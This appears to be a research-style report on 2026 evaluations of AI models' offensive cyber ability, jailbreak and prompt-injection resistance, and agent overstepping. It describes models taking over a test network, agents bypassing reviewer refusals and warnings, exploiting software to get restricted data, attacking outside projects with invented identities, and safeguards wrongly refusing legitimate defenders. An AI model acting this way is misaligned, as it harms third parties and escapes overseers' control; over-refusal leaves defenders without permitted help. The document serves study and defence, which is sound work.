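An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which is still far above anything AISI had seen on The Last Ones in the spring. Sol's failures are less conclusive. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

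News coverage often led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some reports also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the range. AISI spent those months building the range, as Thesis9 points out, so the comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would need to get through it.

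The costs come with another qualification, because AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off. According to Constantin, the GPT-6.2 Astra runs took place between 10 and 13 November, on a version that OpenAI had not yet launched. OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for anyone wanting broader access. An ordinary subscriber therefore can't expect to buy the same attack for $168. The figure is more relevant to someone who gets round the safeguards or has a comparable model without any. (In late 2025, AISI put the lag of models with downloadable weights at four to eight months.)

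Zero Energy also had no security team watching the network and responding. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted nearly two days, and even GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed more than half a day, so an alert team at a real company would have a reasonable chance to notice the intruder and shut it out. AISI's result doesn't show whether either model would have avoided detection, kept its access or done real damage on a live network. Detection might well matter, since Irregular found GPT-6 Astra hardly better than Sol at evading security tools.

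The setup error mainly weakens the claim that the models "broke in", because it gave them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had planned. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. Security testers call this assumed compromise and often choose it deliberately, since one careless employee can be enough to let an intruder in. The test is therefore good evidence that the Astra models can take over a network from a foothold inside it, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside.

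The error probably doesn't explain the whole result. The earlier ranges also gave agents access at the start, and those were still hard for models. Sol probably had the same extra access on Zero Energy, and it failed every time.

Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems and no real users. This may have made it harder to break into, because there were fewer possible ways in, but easier to search. AISI kept internet access off throughout, a sensible precaution given that models in its July cyber evaluations had acted against real people outside the test (AISI, 2026).

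### What AISI still concludes

AISI was struck by the two Astra models' methods as well as their success rate. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and said it had not seen such behaviour in its ranges before.

OpenAI rated both models "Critical". Under its policy, a model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-protected systems, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, when given only a high-level goal. AISI says its results support the rating and show the second ability in particular.

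Whether they do depends partly on what counts as hardened. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference. Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra never beat a fully hardened target mostly concerns individual products. Secure products can still form an insecure network if they are badly connected or configured, so both findings may be right. Zero Energy supports the Critical rating for a carefully designed network that nobody is monitoring. Breaking into such a network is already a serious ability, because many real companies have less careful designs and nobody on duty at night.

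AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and believes the models can probably do more than it has shown. That is reasonable for this network, where the models succeeded every time and AISI never found their limit. It is less certain for a defended network, since AISI hasn't tested the Astra models on one.

The speed of the change surprised AISI, whose chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." It had already revised its expectations several times. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of single cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the new trend. According to Thesis9, AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

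The NCSC published its own response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on the day of the Zero Energy results. In it, the NCSC tells organisations that the progress of leading models changes the risk calculation for all of them. A company doesn't need to wait for a test against live defenders before fixing the weaknesses an agent could use, because they are worth fixing anyway.

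AISI plans to run other developers' models on Zero Energy, which so far has results only for OpenAI's. The next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside, so that AISI can measure breaking in separately from moving around afterwards.

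## Do an agent's defences hold when people attack them?

An agent's defences hold against most attacks, but not reliably against an expert who has a few hours. During 2026, OpenAI's models became much better at refusing disguised hacking requests and at ignoring instructions that outsiders plant in material the models read. But AISI's testers got through the cyber safeguards of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a small share of hijacking attacks still works on GPT-6 Astra.

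The Astra models took over AISI's hardest network when their cyber safeguards were off, so those safeguards determine how much of that ability a stranger can use. A malicious user and an outsider trying to hijack the agent face different defences, so testers treat them separately.

### What a malicious user has to get past

The user first has to persuade the model, which OpenAI has trained to refuse harmful requests. If that works, the classifiers may still block the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal calculations for signs of upcoming harmful output. When they find one, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. Other classifiers read the conversation. A fast one picks out anything related to cybersecurity and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which compares the answer with OpenAI's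 rules.

OpenAI also reviews and restricts accounts. Someone who repeatedly asks for pieces of an attack may trigger an automated review, then a human one, and may lose access. With Astra, OpenAI can also make the model refuse many normally allowed requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. Finally, OpenAI checks past activity for misuse that no single message revealed. This can't undo the help a user has already received, but it can stop the user from getting more.

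Testers attack each layer of defence separately because a strong layer can hide a weak one. If a classifier blocks every harmful answer, nobody learns whether the model would have refused anyway, which matters once someone gets past the classifier. Testers then attack all the layers together because a real attacker has to get past all of them in the same conversation.

Multiplying the failure rates of single layers doesn't reliably predict how often attacks will get past all of them. On OpenAI's fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Sol alone failed to refuse 41%. In a separate test, the system of classifiers that reads conversations missed 19.4% of the cybersecurity cases it should have caught. If these failures were unrelated, about 8% of attacks would get past both layers (0.41 × 0.194). But a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the classifier, which is another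 language model reading the same words. OpenAI tries to reduce this overlap in its biology safeguards by training the refusals separately from the classifiers.

In one test of Sol, blocking stopped most of the attacks that got past the model's trained refusals. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks with no safeguards and no jailbreak, and 83.0% with the jailbreak and blocking switched off. So the jailbreak overcame the trained refusals almost completely and barely reduced the model's skill. With the jailbreak still in use, the success rate fell to 10.0% when OpenAI turned blocking on, and to zero after further fixes.

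That zero applies to one attack, which OpenAI had itself found and then fixed. The more useful finding is that the classifiers provided nearly all the protection against it. For Astra, OpenAI put more effort into the model's own refusals, which makes sense given that result.

OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needs a new trick for each exchange will be slow and will probably get caught. An attacker with a universal jailbreak has to work out how to get past the defences only once, and can then use the agent much as a legitimate tester would.

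### Fixed attacks

The simplest way to test refusals is to collect a set of jailbreaks and try all of them on each new model. This takes little effort, is easy to repeat, and uses the same attacks on every model.

OpenAI built such a set for Astra, covering cybersecurity, biology and violence. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote the jailbreaks, and OpenAI ran them against the model without its production classifiers. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59.0% for Sol and 57.0% for GPT-5.5. The 95% confidence intervals for Astra (88.4–94.4%) and Sol (53.9–64.1%) are far apart, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

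The comparison puts the older models at a disadvantage, however, because OpenAI had told the attackers to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Attacks that worked on earlier models will tend to make a newer one look better by comparison. OpenAI warns that the older models' scores don't represent their performance on ordinary traffic. Astra's own score deserves more attention than the gap. It still failed to refuse about one in twelve cyber jailbreaks. Cybersecurity was its weakest category, and its refusal rates in the other four were between 94.7% and 98.3%.

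OpenAI trains its models on attacks so that they learn to resist them, but a model might learn to recognise one attacker's usual phrasings instead of what makes a request harmful. It would then score very well against that attacker and fail against a new one. To check for this, OpenAI took half of the jailbreaks in each category from an attacker that had contributed nothing to the training data.

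Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks overall. Even if it refused every one from the familiar attackers, it must have refused at least 83% of those from the unfamiliar one. That is still well above Sol's score, so Astra's improvement can't come only from memorising its training attacks.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a fixed set of 1,849 prompts written by people at or for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing. The prompts cover eight kinds of attacker ability and 20 ways of getting a model to cooperate. In September, Scale tried them on six models and had another model judge whether each answer was both offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The two most resistant models gave such answers to fewer than 1% of prompts, and every closed model did so for fewer than 16%.

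Each prompt was a single message, and its writer never saw the model's reply or got a second try, so a rate below 1% doesn't mean the problem is close to solved.

### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker reads the model's answer, works out what went wrong and tries again. OpenAI tests its models against automated attackers of this kind, which are based on its staff's earlier red-teaming and can carry on a conversation over many turns. The scoring is deliberately strict, so if the attacker gets 20 attempts, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them.

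This makes the results noisier as the number of attempts grows. Another model grades the answers, and if it misgrades even one of 20 correct refusals, the test records a failure. OpenAI therefore treated its July results as a rough guide. In those results, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, which suggests that most of Sol's improvement against jailbreaks came from its classifiers. Astra did better than both in September, although OpenAI had kept these attackers out of its training and describes them as quite different from those it used. Astra's result is better evidence of general resistance than results on the fixed set, because Astra faced unfamiliar attackers who could also respond to it.

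### Human experts

AISI's experts have been harder to stop. In April, OpenAI reported that AISI had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. The jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in long agentic tasks.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI for retesting had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards stopped the attack. OpenAI had also hired other outside red-teamers, and it says the final configuration blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that they had found and verified. Blocking known attacks is weaker evidence than withstanding another six hours of attacks by the people who broke the previous version. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 was already available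 in ChatGPT.

AISI had more time to test GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards, and AISI tested them again. By Sol's launch in July, AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked in long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

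These results don't apply directly to an ordinary criminal. AISI could see the classifiers' decisions as it worked and knew the exact wording of OpenAI's rules. A criminal has neither advantage and might also lose the account after a few failed attempts. But a criminal can spend far more than six hours, and needs to find only one universal jailbreak to share with others.

For Astra, OpenAI first retried the cyber jailbreaks that people had reported against earlier models. Neither these nor systematic variations on known attacks led to a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. A search for new methods found further jailbreaks that got help with exploit development, which OpenAI then worked to block. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. To qualify, a jailbreak has to get help that the rules forbid. Testers then measure how much of its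 ability the model keeps, because some jailbreaks confuse a model so badly that its help is of little use.

The companies' failure is encouraging, but it's hard to compare with AISI's successes against the previous two models. Private companies had also tested Sol before launch, and OpenAI fixed everything they found, but AISI still got past its defences in every round.

Experts nearly always succeed eventually, so the time they need is more informative than whether they succeed. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that every leading system AISI had tested was vulnerable, but that the time needed to jailbreak some had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. More capable models weren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies attributes resistance to how much work developers put into their safeguards.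 Seven hours is a big improvement, but an attacker could still spend that long in one working day.

### Hijacking by an outsider

Account limits and cyber classifiers do little against someone who hides instructions in a log file. Much of the defence depends on the model treating text in a file as information, not as instructions from the user. The software around the model can help by requiring the user's approval before the agent sends data or spends money.

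Fixed tests of this skill have quickly become too easy. In one set of tests, attackers had planted instructions in the output of connected services. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of the attacks and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them, and OpenAI has since retired the set. But GPT-5.5's perfect score didn't mean much. The model had learned to handle the known attacks, and OpenAI found that GPT-Red could come up with others that broke nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5.

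OpenAI had been building towards GPT-Red since at least December 2025, when it was using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to find weaknesses in its Atlas browser agent. GPT-Red works in a large collection of simulated situations, each with rules about what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counts as success. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. The same class worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been trained on such attacks.

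OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's approach both to train and to test Astra, so Astra's familiarity with it may explain part of the gain. Gray Swan's results help to show how much of the gain holds against other attackers. Gray Swan assembled 1,810 attacks from its public contests earlier in 2026, covering agents that write code, operate a computer or use other tools. The attacks were designed to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money without permission. In this test, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

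The failure rate fell about threefold on Gray Swan's test, compared with eighteenfold on GPT-Red's. The tests differ in other ways too, and Gray Swan ran Astra with safeguards on. But this gap is what one would expect if Astra had learned some general resistance to injections and extra resistance to GPT-Red's. Gray Swan's figure is probably the better guide to how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

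Even that figure may be too favourable. The attacks came from contests held by April, before Astra's release, so people had presumably developed them against other models. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with Gray Swan, AISI and several AI developers to analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. If Astra is more resistant than the models its test attacks were developed against, those attacks will understate what the same people could do if they targeted Astra directly.

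The contestants broke each of the 13 models at least once. Some models were broken far more often than others, and the more capable ones weren't consistently safer, much as Davies found for jailbreaks. Some families of attack worked across many models and tasks. CAISI suggests that these attacks exploit a weakness in how the models follow instructions. If so, a company couldn't protect itself just by using two models from different developers.

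### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

An outsider who fails to hijack an agent can usually try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 2% chance per attempt, the agent resists any one attack 98% of the time. It resists 15 in a row only 0.98¹⁵ of the time, or about 74%. The attacker therefore has a 26% chance of getting through at least once. Small differences in the rate per attempt become large ones over a long campaign:

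| Chance per attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21% | 3% | 19% |
| 0.6% | 9% | 45% |
| 2% | 26% | 87% |

The top row uses Astra's failure rate against GPT-Red. The other two rows use approximate per-attempt rates that would produce Gray Swan's results for Astra and Sol if every attempt were equally likely to succeed. An agent that resists 98% of individual attempts could still have a one-in-four chance of being compromised over repeated attempts.

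All 13 models in the public contest failed at least once, but how often each one failed is better evidence of its security. If the contestants had spread their 250,000 attempts evenly, each model would have faced about 19,000. By the same formula, even a model that failed only once in 5,000 independent attempts would have had a 98% chance of failing at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent, and this can make the true risk lower or higher than the formula suggests. If two of 100 tasks leave the agent completely vulnerable and the other 98 are completely safe, the average success rate per attempt is 2%, as before. But 15 attempts at each task still succeed on only those two, so the chance of a break-in within 15 attempts is 2% rather than the 26% the formula gives. Repeating the same attack on the same agent in the same situation will often produce the same result.

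Learning from each failure, however, improves an attacker's odds, because the fifteenth attempt may be much better than the first. Once an attack works on the shipping company's agent, the attacker can also try it on every other company that uses the same model, and many of those agents may fail too. But a company that notices the third malicious email can block the sender before the fifteenth arrives, and a developer can suspend a user who keeps trying jailbreaks.

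For these reasons, testers get better evidence by running whole campaigns than by measuring single attempts and applying the formula. OpenAI did this for dots, its always-on agents, which run on Astra and handle email and other work without waiting for instructions. In each of 100 runs, OpenAI sent a dot 500 simulated emails, 166 of which were attacks written by GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red kept refining one email in response to the dot's behaviour. It ran 100 campaigns, averaging about 26 attempts each, and none of those attempts succeeded either.

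Zero successes in 100 campaigns is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.6% per campaign. Astra's training had also already prepared it for attackers like GPT-Red. Human red-teamers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and in how they asked users for confirmation. OpenAI changed the rules for when a dot must ask its user, and says this solved the problems in the situations it retested. It is still working on some known vulnerabilities. OpenAI judged dots fit for release because attacks using these vulnerabilities were often hard to reproduce and typically required a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced methods.

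### When the defences stop the wrong people

A high refusal rate on a jailbreak test is ambiguous, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. On the fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, the small model GPT-6 Luna scored 87.5% and the more capable GPT-6 Sol scored 79.8%. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may arise because it tends to refuse more requests, including legitimate ones.

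Wrongful refusals are especially harmful in cybersecurity because defenders need much of the same help as attackers. A security team often has to build a demonstration exploit to find out whether a flaw is dangerous enough to fix first. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed only 2.4% of these tasks, compared with 92% for the version available to vetted defenders. On tasks from authorised red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system on its owner's behalf, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. A defender without special access therefore gets almost no help from Astra with this work, even when the request is honest. The standard version of Sol completed about as few, at 5% of the exploit tasks and 8% of the red-teaming tasks.

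Some of this is deliberate. Advisers whom OpenAI consulted about GPT-5.5 thought that much authorised research should remain open to everyone, if it concerned the user's own systems, open-source software or a laboratory setup, and its results were defensive. They also thought some advanced work was too sensitive for general release, although verified defenders still needed it. But the model usually can't check who owns the shipping company's network and has to rely on what the user says.

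Testers can measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests and helps with legitimate ones. Oathout and colleagues score the user's request separately from the model's answer. Graders judge the request first, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent question look suspicious. They then ask how much more the user would have to do to cause harm. A user who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only needs a target. Providing the same scanning tool is a moderate failure if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a victim. Scale also writes four versions of a request on the same topic, each riskier than the last, and counts refusing a legitimate one as a failure.

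Even a low rate of wrongful blocking can affect more defenders than attackers. Suppose a model gets 100,000 security requests, 100 of which are malicious. A classifier that catches 80.6% of the malicious ones, the rate OpenAI measured on its difficult test cases, blocks 81 of them. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate requests, it stops 999, or about 12 for every malicious one it blocks. The 1% and the share of malicious requests are made up for illustration, but Oathout and colleagues say that the people asking for this kind of help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders.

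OpenAI has accepted that its safeguards will block some legitimate work. It estimated that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and it let users in ChatGPT and Codex easily retry a blocked request on a less capable model. That may be enough for a student, but less so for a company that chose Sol because the weaker model couldn't find the flaw. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and that they might interrupt legitimate defensive work, long-running tasks and even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

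Better training can reduce the conflict between safety and usefulness. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones across the general range of topics it tests. But in a biology test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, and also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

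The conflict seems milder for hijacking, since an honest user rarely wants the agent to obey a stranger. An agent could still become too suspicious and, for instance, ignore a repair guide that its user had asked it to follow. GPT-Red's training discourages this, because the defending models also have to finish their tasks. OpenAI checked GPT-5.6 for lost abilities and unnecessary refusals, and found that the added resistance had caused neither.

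Refusing a malicious user also achieves less if another model will help. In Scale's test, the most permissive model, whose weights anyone can download, gave harmful and usable answers to 44% of the prompts. An attacker can switch to that model after a refusal. A defender can too, but their company's security rules may forbid it. Strict safeguards make most sense for help that the attacker can't get elsewhere, such as finding and exploiting new flaws in well-protected software, which Astra can do. They make much less sense for an explanation of port scanners, which look for open connections on a network.

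## Does the agent stay within the task it was given?

The newest agents overstep their tasks much less often than earlier ones but still do, especially when nobody has told them the limits. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra was far more restrained than GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra attacked external software projects in about one run in eight. These attacks almost stopped once the instructions prohibited internet use.

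Refusing malicious requests does little to stop an agent from going beyond its task, because the user has asked for something legitimate. OpenAI treats unauthorised action by the model as a separate route to severe harm that needs safeguards during development as well as after release.

### How an honest request can lead to an attack

Suppose the shipping company asks its agent to get into one well-protected server. The agent fails for several hours, then notices that a supplier's computer connects to the server and has much weaker protection. The company's instructions don't mention the supplier, and the supplier never agreed to a test. A human security tester would know to stop and ask, but the agent may treat the supplier's computer as one more part of the problem and break into it to complete the task.

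An agent can go beyond its task without having a hidden goal of its own. OpenAI traces most misaligned behaviour in its coding agents to eagerness to finish the task, combined with a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Anthropic reported something similar for Claude Mythos 5.1. Its monitoring found oversteps in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and in those cases the model was trying to finish the user's task. That is reassuring about the model's aims, but an overstep affects the supplier in the same way whatever the model was trying to do.

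Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026) shows that agents can also go beyond their task during ordinary office work. Irregular built a network for a fictional company, with real servers and applications, and gave routine jobs to agents running on publicly available models. In one experiment, an employee asked for a fact that appeared only in a restricted document. One agent searched the company's internal wiki while another supervised it. The searching agent correctly reported that it couldn't get the document because access was restricted. But the supervising agent had instructions not to accept refusals, so it kept demanding another attempt in increasingly frantic terms. Eventually the searching agent found a flaw in the wiki's software, exploited it and returned the restricted information.

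Nobody had asked for an attack or mentioned security. But the supervising agent's instructions told it to have its helpers work creatively around obstacles, which a human employee might also take as encouragement. Irregular says that developers commonly include such instructions because they make agents more successful. It thinks other contributing factors were the freedom to run any command, security messages that drew the agent's attention to the obstacle, and the pressure the two agents put on each other.

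Irregular's other two experiments are weaker evidence of unprompted attacks, because both began with a malicious user. One user asked an agent to save a harmful file on a backup server, and the other asked a pair of agents to publish a password. The agents usually refused, but in some runs they disabled or bypassed the company's defences without being told to. Irregular gives no rates for any of the three experiments and doesn't name the models, so the study shows that agents can behave like this but not how often.

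It also cites a case from outside the laboratory. In February 2026, a coding agent trying to stop a web server ran into a login barrier. The agent found another way to gain full control of the machine instead of reporting the problem.

### OpenAI's honeypot test

A propensity test recreates these conditions. Testers pick a task that the agent will probably fail, make a tempting shortcut available and record what the agent does. They also give it an acceptable alternative, such as stopping or asking for help. As in a capability test, they usually switch the safeguards off, to see what the model would do if no monitor stopped it.

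OpenAI built its honeypot test after agents working on ExploitGym tasks compromised Hugging Face systems. The test uses the hardest ExploitGym tasks, some of which may be unsolvable, and adds a second flag outside the assigned program, in services that look like part of the surrounding test infrastructure. Reaching this flag takes about as much work as some of the easier ExploitGym tasks, so an agent is unlikely to do it by accident. OpenAI didn't block access to these services, but it expected a well-aligned model to treat them as off limits no matter how many of its legitimate attempts had failed.

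Sol attacked the second target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra captured the real flag in only 1.3% of runs, so success at the assigned task can't explain why it didn't attack the second target as a shortcut. Lack of skill is also an unlikely explanation, since Astra is the stronger hacker and the second target was easier than the first.

OpenAI also checked whether the models considered contacting other agents during these tasks. In a sample of Sol's runs, 43% contained some speculation about other agents and how to reach them. Astra considered contacting other agents in under 4% of runs and arguably tried to in 0.2%.

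OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, but a rate of 0.2% implies at least 400. If the honeypot result covers the same runs, zero attacks would still be consistent with a true attack rate of up to about 1%. A bigger limitation is that the test used only two planted services and one kind of task.

OpenAI says it did not create honeypot exercises in training to prepare Astra for this test. It did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other tasks. Astra's result is therefore some evidence that this training led to restraint in a new situation, which is more useful than restraint in situations the model has practised.

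### After a refusal or a warning

OpenAI tested how agents react when a command is blocked in the middle of a task. In its coding tool Codex, a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox. If it blocks one, it sends the agent an instruction not to try anything substantially similar. Each test run started just after such a refusal. The agent could stop or look for a safer alternative, but it failed if it retried a similar command or tried to bypass the reviewer.

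Another test starts after a warning from the software the agent is using, such as a message denying access or citing a content policy. The agent fails if it looks for another way to do what the warning was meant to prevent. OpenAI built both tests after Astra had finished training, so neither test can have been part of its training.

OpenAI also tested the models in simulated workplace software, such as email, messaging and sales tools. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a written policy on when the agent should ask for the user's approval.

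In another test, an agent given a browsing task could reach a simulated message board that urged it to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information.

| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round the reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome at work, without the approval policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
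| Caused a misaligned outcome at work, with the approval policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Followed improper instructions on the message board | 52% | 0% |

Nearly all of Sol's failures after a refusal were repeat attempts. It went further in only 0.3% of runs, exploiting gaps in how OpenAI had set up the reviewer.

Both models overstepped much more often after a warning than after a refusal. This is likely because the reviewer explicitly tells the agent not to try again when it refuses a request, whereas a warning such as an access error could be either a rule or a technical fault. OpenAI notes that most of the warnings concerned low-stakes situations and that its other controls would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. Even so, Astra's 19% rate suggests that it does not reliably respect boundaries.

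The approval policy more than halved Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes in workplace tasks. Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tasks without the policy and 7.4% with it. Astra's overall rate barely changed, perhaps because its training had already covered much of the policy. With the policy, Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tasks. That rate is low given that the tasks were deliberately difficult, but it would still be a concern in an agent that can spend a company's money.

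The message board result is surprising because Sol had resisted the great majority of indirect prompt injections in OpenAI's automated tests. The board may have been a harder test, since OpenAI revised it repeatedly to bring out bad behaviour. The board also presented the instructions as messages from other agents, which Sol may have been more likely to follow than instructions hidden in a file.

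### Replaying real work

Tests with planted temptations show what can go wrong, but not how often it happens in normal use. To better estimate this, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, then had Sol and Astra each redo that turn. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so the agents couldn't change anything real. A monitor then rated the severity of any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4.

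A rating of 3 means the model did something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or switching off monitoring. Sol received 73 flags at that level or above and Astra received 34, or 53% fewer. Neither model received a 4, the rating for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, although the true reduction could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%.

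Astra's rate is roughly one serious flag per 1,600 tasks. That is rare for one user, but a company running 10,000 of these tasks a day would see about six serious flags daily. Low-severity flags were far more common, at 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. OpenAI says they typically involve overstating confidence or success.

In the serious cases, agents overstepped while carrying out ordinary requests. A user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it used a service's secret credential to read workplace messages without asking. Another asked for an urgent software update, and Astra altered a safeguard that was blocking it. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, the one category OpenAI singles out as having worsened. This is concerning in an agent that can break into networks.

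The replay is the system card's best evidence about everyday work, because staff had set the tasks for their own purposes and not to catch a model misbehaving. But each model produced only the last turn, so the test would miss problems that build up over a long session. OpenAI's staff may also use agents differently from its customers. The simulation was good but not perfect. When a judge was shown an original and a replayed Astra run and had to identify the original, it picked the replayed one 42.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for a perfect simulation.

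The monitor also relied on each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, so flags could have dropped partly because the monitor missed more. This probably matters less for serious cases, since OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can usually recognise highly destructive actions without the reasoning.

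### AISI's simulated supply-chain test

In the same system card, OpenAI describes a different test of Astra, run by AISI. The agent gets a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts have failed, and it appears to have internet access that somebody left on by accident. AISI wanted to see whether Astra would go outside the exercise and mount a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software to attack its users.

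AISI based the test on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. In one set of AISI's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This time, other models simulated every tool and website, so the agent could not reach anything real.

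Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet. Its actions included writing malicious code for an outside project and inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. It sometimes made honest contributions first to win their trust. Such deception takes planning and is much worse than retrying a blocked command.

AISI then reworded the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly. The change reduced the rate at which Astra went out of scope thirtyfold, to 2 of 500 runs. Those two runs still matter because ambiguous instructions can no longer explain them.

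OpenAI reports that Astra discussed the scope of the exercise in every run of a subset that AISI chose as more likely to produce overstepping, so it had not simply forgotten to consider the limits. It often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission. But it sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases its reasoning showed that it knew they were automated.

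### How both sets of results can be true

OpenAI mostly compares Astra with Sol, while AISI's result is for Astra alone, so Astra could be much more restrained than Sol and still go out of scope in 12% of AISI's runs. OpenAI's own tests also found many cases where Astra overstepped when it met an ambiguous warning.

How clearly the limits were stated explains part of the pattern. Astra never tried to get round a reviewer that had told it to stop, and it almost never used the internet for attacks when AISI had ruled that out. It overstepped more when it had to infer the limit from an error message or from silence. This fits OpenAI's account of agents that treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

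The honeypot test doesn't fit this explanation, because Astra had to infer the limit there too and never crossed it. Astra may have learned not to cheat on a test more thoroughly than not to harm strangers. Taking a flag from the test's own infrastructure is plainly cheating, which OpenAI's training penalises. But real attackers do go through outside software, so a model that has to think like an attacker may treat this as a legitimate method, particularly if the internet connection looks like permission to use it. Neither OpenAI nor AISI has tested this second explanation directly.

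Anthropic's tests also suggest that stating the limits helps. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new models before deployment. The agent gets a routine task in a sandbox that testers have deliberately weakened, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misaligned behaviour far less often than earlier models did.

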